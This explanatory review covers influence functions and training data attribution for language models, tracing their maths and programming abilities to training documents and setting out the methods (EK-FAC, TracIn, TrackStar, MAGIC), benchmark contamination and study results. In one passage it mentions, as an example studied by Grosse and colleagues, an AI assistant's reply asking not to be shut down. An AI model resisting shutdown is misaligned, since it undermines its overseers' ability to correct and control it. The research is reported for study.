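# Tracing Language Models' Mathematical and Programming Abilities to Their Training Data with Influence Analysis

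## What it means to trace an ability to training data

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Influence analysis, one such method, estimates how the behaviour would differ if an example had been given slightly more or less weight during training. Researchers have used it on language models to find out which documents a model's ability to solve an equation or write a function depends on. To judge a claim such as "mathematical ability comes from code", readers need to know something about how these models learn.

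### How training works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the training program feeds the model an enormous collection of general documents and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning repeats this on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as maths problems with worked solutions. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics, the reward can be as simple as the rule that Wu, Zhang and colleagues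 (2025) describe in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

The training stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 81 million documents in an intermediate stage, and 1.7 million for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. The stages after pretraining together contain less than one per cent of the tokens.

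Pretraining and fine-tuning reduce the model's loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, so it is close to zero when that probability is high and large when it is low. The log-likelihood of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 and log-likelihood ln 0.36, or about −1.02 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

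Influence studies of maths and code mostly trace the log-likelihood of an answer, or the loss, which is its negative. People usually care about accuracy, but an answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the parameters mostly leaves it as it was, so there is no slope to measure. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, therefore use the average log-likelihood of correct answers as a stand-in. Influence on this stand-in may not carry over to accuracy. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, knew of no earlier work showing that influence on the loss does so, and tested it themselves.

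The slope is called the gradient. It lists, for every parameter, whether the loss rises or falls when that parameter is increased slightly, and how steeply. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training consists of repeated small steps in the opposite direction. Each training document has its own gradient and so does each answer, so they can be compared. If the step that lowers the loss on a document also lowers the loss on an answer, then to a first approximation the document helps the answer.

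### Influence as a counterfactual

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's prediction would change if one training point were missing. One could test this by training a model, deleting one document from the training data, training again in the same way, and comparing the log-likelihood of the same answer under the two models. The document had a positive influence if removing it made the answer less likely, and a negative influence if removing it made the answer more likely. Some papers use the opposite sign, including *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), where a positive score marks text that hurts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask what would happen if a document were added. For very small changes in a document's weight, adding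 and removing have equal and opposite effects.

Nobody can run this experiment on a large model by removing each document in turn and retraining. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that would take about 3.2 billion more training runs. Koh and Liang called retraining for each removed point "prohibitively slow" even for their models, which were tiny by today's standards.

A second problem, which more money would not solve, is that one document among billions probably changes the result by less than the ordinary variation between two training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A document's influence on a particular answer therefore seems to be specific to one training run.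 Claims about models in general need to be about something coarser, such as a kind of document.

Influence functions avoid the retraining by using gradients and the curvature of the loss to predict its result. They still require a lot of compute. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking the pretraining documents for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining itself, because every document needs its own gradient. They therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and shared the computation across 80 questions. Documents outside such a sample cannot appear in the ranking, and Grosse and colleagues, who also searched only a fraction of the corpus, say they likely missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

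### Resemblance is a different question

People who ask where a model's answer comes from may want one of two things, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for a source that supports or matches the output, whether or not that source is in the training data. Contributive attribution, which includes influence analysis, looks for the training text that led the model to produce the output.

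OLMoTrace is the best-known tool for matching a model's output against its full training data. It takes a response from an OLMo model and finds every run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data and would no longer match if extended. It keeps the long runs made of uncommon tokens, about 23 for an average-length response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. A sorted index of the corpus lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds.

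In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model correctly solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the post-training data. The match does not show that the model could do the calculation because of that document, since the same fact must appear in many others and deleting one would probably change nothing. Liu and colleagues use the heuristic that overlapping text is likely to be influential, but they warn users against treating a match as a cause.

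Text matching also misses sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. A programmer would still call it the same code, but each new name interrupts the verbatim match. OLMoTrace, a text-matching tool, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell roughly 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

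A training example's influence on a model's output for a given input can be unrelated to how closely the example resembles that input or output. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the training images that hurt its recognition of a given 7 were also 7s. Their different shape made the model less sure of the given 7, an effect that comparing pixels does not detect. In language models, the difference between influence and resemblance depends on model size. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages shared few words with the reply and were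 about wanting to survive.

Influence is not the better tool for every purpose. Worledge and colleagues point out that influence methods also flag training text whose content has no bearing on the output, which is little help in finding the source of a false statement. They suggest that showing a model has memorised a passage would require both an exact match in the training text and evidence that the matching text was highly influential.

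### Why a good test score leaves the question open

Researchers measure mathematical and programming ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for grading the answers. Studies in this field repeatedly use five of them.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released, has 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems at grade-school level, each taking two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
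- MATH is larger and a good deal harder, and many papers test on a selection of 500 of its problems under the name MATH-500.
- AIME is an American high-school competition; according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the 2025 edition has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it by exact match.
- MBPP consists of about 1,000 short Python tasks, each with three automated tests.
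- LiveCodeBench covers a wider range of coding work, including repairing faulty code and predicting what a program will output.

A high score on any of these would be good evidence of ability if the model had not been trained on the problems. Contamination, the leakage of test material into training data, can be very hard to detect. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test problems until the usual check, a search for shared runs of words, no longer caught them. For example, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". Training on the reworded GSM8K test set raised the score of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the original test set from 28.7% to 95.3%.

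Yang and colleagues did this on purpose, while Wu and colleagues looked for leakage that had happened by accident. Wu's team gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both scored zero on a benchmark published after the Qwen model. Similarly, the Qwen model completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. The completion rate alone is weak evidence of leakage, however. When shown 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, which neither model can have seen, Qwen still completed 5 of the 30 and Llama completed 3, presumably because competition problems tend to end in stock phrases. The stronger evidence is the difference between old and new problems. *MathArena* (2025) also finds such a difference, with many models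 scoring 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would suggest.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for training items that match a test problem in substance but not in wording. They covered all the post-training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming site CodeForces. The best single decontamination method they tried would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones. When they fine-tuned the model on reworded versions of half of MBPP, its accuracy on the other half rose by 7 points. A model can therefore succeed on problems with no duplicate in the fine-tuning set because it trained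 on closely related ones, though across their experiments such gains mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks.

They define a duplicate broadly, counting a training item if it poses a more general task that includes the test problem or supplies the insight needed to solve it. One of the MBPP tasks is to flatten a nested list, and a large collection of Python code almost certainly contains a function that does that. Contamination of this kind is hard to distinguish from learning to program. A model can get the same score by recalling the problem, by having trained on close variants or by applying a general method. To tell these apart, one has to look at the training data that influenced the answer. Ruis and colleagues use influence functions to do this because, they argue, test data can no longer be kept separate from training data when corpora contain trillions of tokens.

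### From digit classifiers to language models

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. When Koh and Liang brought them into modern machine learning, they used models small enough to retrain repeatedly. In a digit-recognition task, they deleted each of the 500 highest-scoring training images in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. The model was a simple linear classifier, to which the theory applies as written. Larger networks proved much harder, and by 2023 the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions had 300 million parameters.

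Grosse and colleagues then applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature that requires less computation. They reported that as models grow, the training text that influences mathematical and programming answers becomes more abstractly related to the question. They also acknowledged that influence functions for neural networks match real retraining poorly and are better understood as estimating the response of a model held close to its present parameters. The study covered only pretraining data. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues applied the method to mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that the models draw more on documents that demonstrate procedures than on documents that contain answers.

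In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They partly blamed the approximations, but their more basic objection was that a model's parameters can change without changing what the model does.

In 2025, Kou and colleagues moved from pretraining to fine-tuning data, scoring maths and coding examples for their effect on both skills. Validating influence estimates has also become more pressing. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that existing estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the true effect of removing data, and proposes differentiating through the training process. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) judge scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support which ability, so they compare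 whole regions of the corpus.

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models learning arithmetic from scratch by deleting sets of training blocks and retraining. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the predicted order of effects closely matched the actual order, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full training run, the calculation overflowed, and after a fix the correlation was about 0.2, close to chance. The larger of their two models has 152 million parameters, less than 1/300 the size of the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied.

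## How an influence score is computed

An influence study ranks training documents by their estimated effect on an answer that a model has given. The ranking depends on the gradient of the answer, the gradient of each document, and an estimate of how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the model's parameters. The researcher has to decide which quantity to trace before computing any of these.

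### Choosing what to trace

The traced quantity, f, is a function of the model's parameters, θ. Studies of maths and code use a log-likelihood as f because accuracy has no gradient. Researchers must still choose which text to take the log-likelihood of, and over how many questions.

For each question, Ruis and colleagues defined f as the log-likelihood of the model's complete response, including its working. For the prompt "Calculate the answer: (7 - 4) * 7", f covers the intermediate result 3, the final answer 21, and the connecting text about evaluating the brackets first. They used only problem types on which the model answered at least 80 of 100 trial questions correctly. These were two-step arithmetic for the 7-billion-parameter model, linear equations for the 35-billion-parameter model, and slopes of lines for both.

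The score depends on the whole response, including any mistakes. For example, one question asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The model correctly found the ratio 19/−19, then wrote "Multiply the ratio by -1 to reverse the direction of the line", which would give 1, but still finished with the right answer, −1. A document raises f if it makes this mistaken step more likely, or even if it only makes "Therefore, the slope" more likely. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions on pretraining data, warns more generally that a high score may come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the one under study.

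A long response usually has more log-likelihood to gain than a short one, so raw scores are hard to compare between questions. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the response's information content, which is its negative log-likelihood in nats. If a document adds 0.05 to the log-likelihood of both a 1.02-nat response and a 20-nat response, its normalised scores are 0.049 and 0.0025. The division doesn't change how documents rank for a single question, because all their scores are divided by the same number. It matters when comparing questions, for example to see whether arithmetic depends less on single documents than factual recall does.

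Kou and colleagues wanted one ranking for a whole skill. Their f is the mean log-likelihood over 100 randomly chosen problems that the model had answered correctly:

f(θ) = (1/100) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ its correct answer. If a document helps with only one of the 100 problems, the average keeps a hundredth of that help, so documents with a broad effect rise to the top. The formula does not divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length, which gives long solutions more weight than short ones. It also leaves out every problem that the model gets wrong.

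An influence score can get closer to accuracy than this, because the probability of sampling a right answer does have a gradient. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that can use this gradient. The user supplies several responses to the same prompt with a reward for each, and the library weights the gradient of each response's log-likelihood by how its reward compares with the group's average. The paper presents this as a tool for behaviours that only a judge can grade, but a maths reward of 1 or 0 would work just as well.

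### From extra weight to a formula

Suppose that training has continued until the average loss over all N documents is as low as it can go, at parameters θ*. Now give one document, z, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise

(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L is the loss on a document. The lowest point of this new total lies slightly away from θ*. Influence is the rate at which it moves as ε increases from zero.

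At a lowest point the gradient is zero. Writing J for the average loss and θ(ε) for the new lowest point, this means that for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature: how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in f, and the result is the influence score:

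I = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L.

Adding a copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing it to ε = −1/N, so the formula predicts that f changes by I/N or −I/N. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. interpret their scores on a scale where 1 means an extra copy raises the log-probability of the whole response by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. If f is a loss instead of a log-likelihood, the score's sign flips.

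An example with two parameters shows why curvature matters. Let H = diag(4, 1), so that the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, and let ∇f = (−1, −2). The answer becomes more likely when either parameter decreases, and its likelihood is twice as sensitive to the second. Document A has gradient ∇L = (2, 1), and document B has ∇L = (4, 0).

Without the curvature, the score is −∇f · ∇L. This gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 for A and 1×4 + 2×0 = 4 for B, so the two documents tie. Including the curvature divides the first component of each document's gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. A's gradient becomes (0.5, 1), which gives a score of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and B's becomes (1, 0), which gives a score of 1.

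Document B has a large gradient, but only on a parameter that the rest of the training data tightly constrains, so that parameter moves little. Document A has a smaller gradient on the second parameter, which is less constrained and affects the answer most. A method that compares only gradients gives the two documents the same score.

### Networks that have not converged

The derivation assumed that the loss has a unique lowest point and that training had reached it. Neither is true for a large language model. Developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, and at that point the loss may curve downwards in some directions. If the second entry of H were −1 instead of 1, document A's score would change from 2.5 to −1.5, from helpful to harmful. Large networks also have many directions in which the parameters can move with almost no effect on the loss. If the second entry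 were 0.001, A's score would be 2,000.5, and if that entry were zero, H would have no inverse.

Grosse and colleagues deal with both problems by asking a slightly different question, which they take from earlier work. They start from the final parameters θˢ, converged or not, and look for new parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

- a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data,
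- the loss on document z, multiplied by ε,
- a penalty for moving the parameters, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

When ε is zero, the best choice is to change nothing, so θˢ is a proper lowest point of this new objective and the derivation works as before. It gives

I = −∇f · (G + λ)⁻¹∇L,

where "+ λ" means adding λ to every entry on the matrix's diagonal. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation of H that treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. It never curves downwards.

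The number λ, called damping, sets a minimum on the curvature used for every direction. Grosse and colleagues set it, layer by layer, to a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-parameter example, that would be 0.25, and the scores would be 2.07 for A and 0.94 for B. With a damping of 100, they would be 0.039 and 0.038, close to the tie that results from ignoring curvature. The choice of λ can therefore change a ranking. If λ is too small, poorly measured flat directions dominate the scores, and if it is too large, the compute-intensive curvature estimate has little effect on the ranking.

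Influence scores concern only small changes to the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss some of what happens during training, including the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that together carry out a procedure). If a model built a circuit for addition early in pretraining, the documents responsible might not have high scores at the end.

### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

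For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full matrix G would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Earlier studies avoided writing it out by using an iterative method called LiSSA, which gets closer to the product of the inverse matrix and ∇f with every step. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often need thousands of steps, and the procedure must be repeated for every query. EK-FAC instead fits a compact description of the curvature once per model and reuses it for all queries.

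The method works on layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, for example, has 64 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries.

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own curvature matrix and the interactions between layers drop out.
2. Run a sample of documents through the model. For every token, record the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient with respect to its outputs, g. The gradient for the weight between input j and output k is then simply aⱼ × gₖ.
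3. Average the products of inputs with inputs into one matrix, and the products of output gradients with output gradients into another. For the layer above, these hold 16 million and 256 million numbers. Combining the two into an estimate of the curvature assumes that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. Older K-FAC, on which EK-FAC builds, goes no further than this.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the two matrices. Together they define a new set of axes for the layer's weights, along which the estimated curvature is diagonal, as in the two-parameter example.
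5. Run documents through again and measure the mean squared gradient along each new axis. These measurements replace the values that K-FAC would have inferred, and they are the "eigenvalue correction" in the name.
6. For each query, rotate ∇f to the new axes, divide each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and rotate back.

The gradients in these steps differ from the ones used in training. At each position, the software samples a next token from the model's predictions and computes the gradient as if that token were correct, because the average over such samples gives G. Using the actual next token would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which has less favourable properties.

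Step 5 also partly corrects an error from step 3, which treated the tokens in a document as independent. If all 512 tokens in a document had identical gradients, the true curvature would be 512 times what it would be if they were independent. Real text falls between these extremes, and where it falls varies by axis, so Grosse and colleagues use whole-document gradients for the measurement. Some error remains because the axes themselves still come from step 3's assumption.

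Step 6 yields one vector per query. A document's score is the negative dot product of this vector and the document's gradient, so the difficult inversion happens once per query rather than once per document.

The compact description of the example layer still takes 336 million numbers, more than five times as many as the layer has weights. Ruis and colleagues estimated about 70 billion curvature values for their smaller model and about 320 billion for the larger one, using 100,000 documents spread evenly over pretraining. Computing the document gradients still took more compute than estimating these values.

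### What the approximations leave out

All three studies compute influence only through the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They treat attention, which moves information between tokens, as fixed. Grosse and colleagues justify this by arguing that the MLP layers contain most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, though they concede that this approach probably misses some patterns of influence. The point about factual knowledge is less reassuring for mathematics. To multiply 3 by 7 in the second line of a solution, a model has to use attention to retrieve the 3 from the first line. A document that mainly improved this skill could have a low score.

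Another approximation saves memory. A program that reads each document only once must hold the vectors for all its queries at once, and each vector has one number for every weight in the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximate each layer's part of a vector with a matrix of rank 32, stored as a sum of 32 outer products. For the layer with 64 million weights, this reduces the numbers stored to 640,000, one hundredth of the original. On their 52-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly the same with and without compression.

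Ruis and colleagues used a faster version of this compression and also split the large curvature matrices into blocks, two for the smaller model and four for the larger. They measured the combined effect on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. With compression alone, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the uncompressed ones, and adding four blocks lowered it to 0.93. These losses are small, but the test does not measure the effect of EK-FAC's own simplifications, because the uncompressed scores include them too. It also does not show that the losses stay small at 35 billion parameters.

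The pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so Ruis and colleagues took the answers and their gradients from fine-tuned versions of the two models. They took the document gradients and the curvature from the versions before fine-tuning. The formula therefore combines gradients from two sets of parameters, which is reasonable only if fine-tuning left the relevant curvature roughly unchanged.

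Researchers can also reduce computation by scoring fewer documents. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results and hides cases where the model generalises from text with little overlap in wording. The filter seems poorly suited to mathematics, because a page that explains how to find a slope may share no numbers, and few words, with a particular slope problem. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most of their queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered passages would find as many highly influential ones as the word search did.

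### Cheaper methods

The simplest alternative leaves out the curvature and multiplies the gradients. TracIn does this at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the products, weighting each by the size of the training steps at that point. With only the final checkpoint, it reduces to the plain product that could not separate documents A and B. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, first converts each document's gradient into the update the optimiser would make from it.

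Grosse and colleagues compared the plain gradient product with EK-FAC on an 810-million-parameter model. The passages ranked highest by EK-FAC were clearly related to the query, while those ranked highest by the plain product had no noticeable relationship to it. Ruis and colleagues found, however, that after a single pass over a fine-tuning set, gradient products were almost as good as EK-FAC at picking out examples that mattered for accuracy. They suggest that curvature, which EK-FAC accounts for, becomes more important as training gets longer. A gradient product may therefore be enough for a quick look at a small fine-tuning set.

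TRAK and TrackStar multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. TrackStar also corrects for curvature using the empirical Fisher and rescales the gradients using statistics from the optimiser.

Gradients reduced to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix are small enough to store on a disk. For 5 million documents and a 7-billion-parameter model with, say, 200 weight matrices, they take about 2 terabytes at two bytes per number, while full gradients would take 70 petabytes. A researcher can then ask new questions months later without running the documents through the model again, whereas Ruis and colleagues had to fix all their questions in advance. TrackStar is therefore the natural choice for a large corpus and an open-ended list of questions.

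### Following the training run

The methods so far use one or a few snapshots of the model. Datamodels instead measure the effect of data directly, by training many models on different random subsets of the data and fitting a simple rule that predicts a model's output from the examples in its subset. The Shapley value is a complete version of this idea that averages an example's effect over every possible subset, but even thirty examples have more than a billion subsets. Retraining on a few hundred subsets is practical for a small model and a small fine-tuning set, but not for pretraining documents. In the small setting, researchers can also use the results to check the other methods.

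*MAGIC* needs only one training run per query. It treats training as one long calculation that starts from the weight of each example and ends with f, and it differentiates backwards through every update. This gives the exact derivative of f with respect to each example's weight, without assuming convergence or approximating the curvature.

The method requires the researcher to be able to repeat the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. The scores therefore describe only that run, unless the researcher averages over several runs with different random seeds. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth and need adjusting first.

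A single calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the compute required at about that of training the model. Eighty queries would therefore take about as much compute as eighty training runs, while EK-FAC can handle all eighty in a single pass over the documents. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying calculation at scale, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

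SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues compared it with three other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of that text, and correlated each method's predicted effects with the measured ones for 50 test passages.

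| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

They advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows, especially when the exact order of the top documents matters. Often only a model's final parameters are public, as with Llama and Qwen, which rules out MAGIC and SOURCE for pretraining. Outsiders can still use both methods on their own fine-tuning runs.

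Running more than one method is worthwhile when several are feasible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture. It also notes that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they want to make.

### Software and hardware

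Kronfluence is the standard open implementation of EK-FAC. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues found that it could not handle models above about 1 billion parameters, so they wrote their own version. On GPT-2, the new version's scores correlated at 0.993 with Kronfluence's. Quirke and colleagues now give Kronfluence's limit as Llama 3 8B.

Their own library, Bergson, supports MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. It can store gradients on disk for later queries, or score documents as it processes them and keep only the scores. It also works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Computing gradients only for those matrices makes the gradients orders of magnitude smaller.

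The newest of these tools is *dattri-LLM*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Instead of a layer's full gradient, it can store the layer's inputs and output gradients, from which the full gradient can be computed exactly. For the layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, this saves memory on any text shorter than 3,200 tokens. In its developers' own benchmarks, the library is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor, and it ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs. Part of its advantage over Kronfluence and Bergson comes from compressing the curvature matrices, which the other two kept at full size. Each speed test scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text that Ruis and colleagues searched.

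The library includes a newer method, AdamW-influence, which tracks an example's effect through the training run and accounts for the optimiser's internal state. On GPT-2, it predicted the effect of removing single examples slightly better than MAGIC, with a correlation of 0.845 against 0.833, and took less time. The test's training run had only 16 updates, so it is too early to say whether the method would do as well over a realistic run.

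A university group can obtain the hardware needed to compute influence scores for fine-tuning data. Kou and colleagues did all their training and scoring on servers with eight A100 GPUs each. They fitted EK-FAC on the complete fine-tuning set and truncated examples at 4,096 tokens.

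## Mathematical reasoning traced to individual pretraining documents

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ranked passages of pretraining text by their influence on a few mathematical and programming answers, using models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The maths questions came from GSM8K. For programming, they took parts of well-known algorithms and replaced informative function and variable names with letters such as A, B and C, so that a model could recognise the algorithm only by its structure.

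In one of the maths questions, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. For the smallest model, one influential passage came from a lawsuit over a fatal lift accident. It contained no mathematics but repeatedly mentioned the clips that should have held the lift in place. Five higher-ranked passages merely repeated a word such as "add". For the largest model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem. The second explained why people have fewer friends, on average, than their friends do, by adding up the friends of four girls and dividing by four.

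The programming results changed with model size in a similar way. One query was an unfinished Python binary search with disguised names. A binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a passage that repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest, they show a Java binary search with ordinary names, so shared names cannot explain the match. They picked this passage, which ranked third after filtering, because it was an interesting case. The two passages ranked above it were Python and Java code less closely related to the query, and the smallest model's top 100 also included real code. The small and large models therefore differ in degree, and the evidence for a difference in maths and code comes from chosen examples rather than a count.

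No single one of these passages had much influence on the largest model. The Java program had an influence score of 0.015, so an extra copy would make the completion about 1.5% more likely. The passage about friends scored 0.081, or about 8%. Low scores alone do not rule out memorisation, and the content of the top passages is better evidence of whether the model memorised its answers. When Grosse and colleagues tested the method on six famous quotations, the top passages always contained the exact words, yet the top score for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* was only 0.009. Presumably the line is so common that no single copy makes much difference.

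EK-FAC also gives an influence score for each layer. Influence was concentrated in the middle layers for maths and programming queries, and in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations. For two other queries, computing influence from the middle layers alone turned up passages related to the query more by theme than by wording. This fits the idea that large models draw on methods when they solve problems, but a handful of questions is too few to show whether a model draws on the same documents whenever it solves a given kind of problem.

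### Comparing reasoning with recall

Ruis and colleagues designed their 2024 study to test whether language models answer maths questions by retrieving answers or by applying a general method, which they treated as two extremes. A model that retrieves its answers would depend strongly on a few documents containing the answer or its steps, and those documents would be of little use for other questions. If the model had learned a general method, it would depend weakly on many documents, and the same documents would help with every question that calls for the method. The study compared maths questions with factual ones, which a model can answer only from what it has stored.

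The study used two versions of Cohere's Command R, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 35 billion (35B), both pretrained on the same data. It gave each model 40 maths questions, 40 factual questions and 20 controls. Half of the maths questions were about slopes and were the same for both models. The rest were arithmetic for the 7B model and linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91, for the 35B model.

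The requirement of 80% accuracy kept these tasks simple. No question could require a fraction as output, and x had to be positive in the equations for the 35B model to reach 80%. The factual questions were harder for the models, each of which answered half of them wrongly. The results therefore describe school mathematics that the models had largely mastered, and may not extend to problems near the limit of a model's ability.

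Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long, by taking six from every batch of the training run. The sample therefore reflects both the mixture of text and the order in which the models were trained on it.

The controls resemble the other questions but give the answer in the prompt. One states that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is 29,029 feet high, the height of Everest, and asks for the mountain's name and height. Another reads: "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" If shared topics, numbers or phrasing were enough to produce a pattern in the influence scores, the pattern should also appear for the controls.

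### Whether the same documents help with similar questions

Every document has an influence score for each question, so Ruis and colleagues compared pairs of questions by correlating their scores across 5 million documents. They found positive correlations between many questions of the same mathematical type, with p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸, and mostly none between factual questions or between questions of different types. They took this as a sign of procedural knowledge, because questions of the same type share a method but use different numbers.

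With 5 million documents, such p-values mean very little, and the argument depends on how large the correlations are. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√5,000,000, or 0.00045, so a correlation of 0.0025 is enough to reach the reported significance. With a correlation that small, one set of scores would account for less than 0.001% of the variation in the other.

For the 7B model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32, so one question's scores explain about 10% of the variation in the other's. For the 35B model, the average correlation between two linear equation questions was only 0.16. The average between two factual questions was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Between two control questions that imitate maths questions, it was 0.06 and 0.10, respectively.

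The correlations varied widely around their averages, so Ruis and colleagues also counted the pairs of questions within each group that had a higher correlation than any question in the group had with a question of another kind.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
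| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
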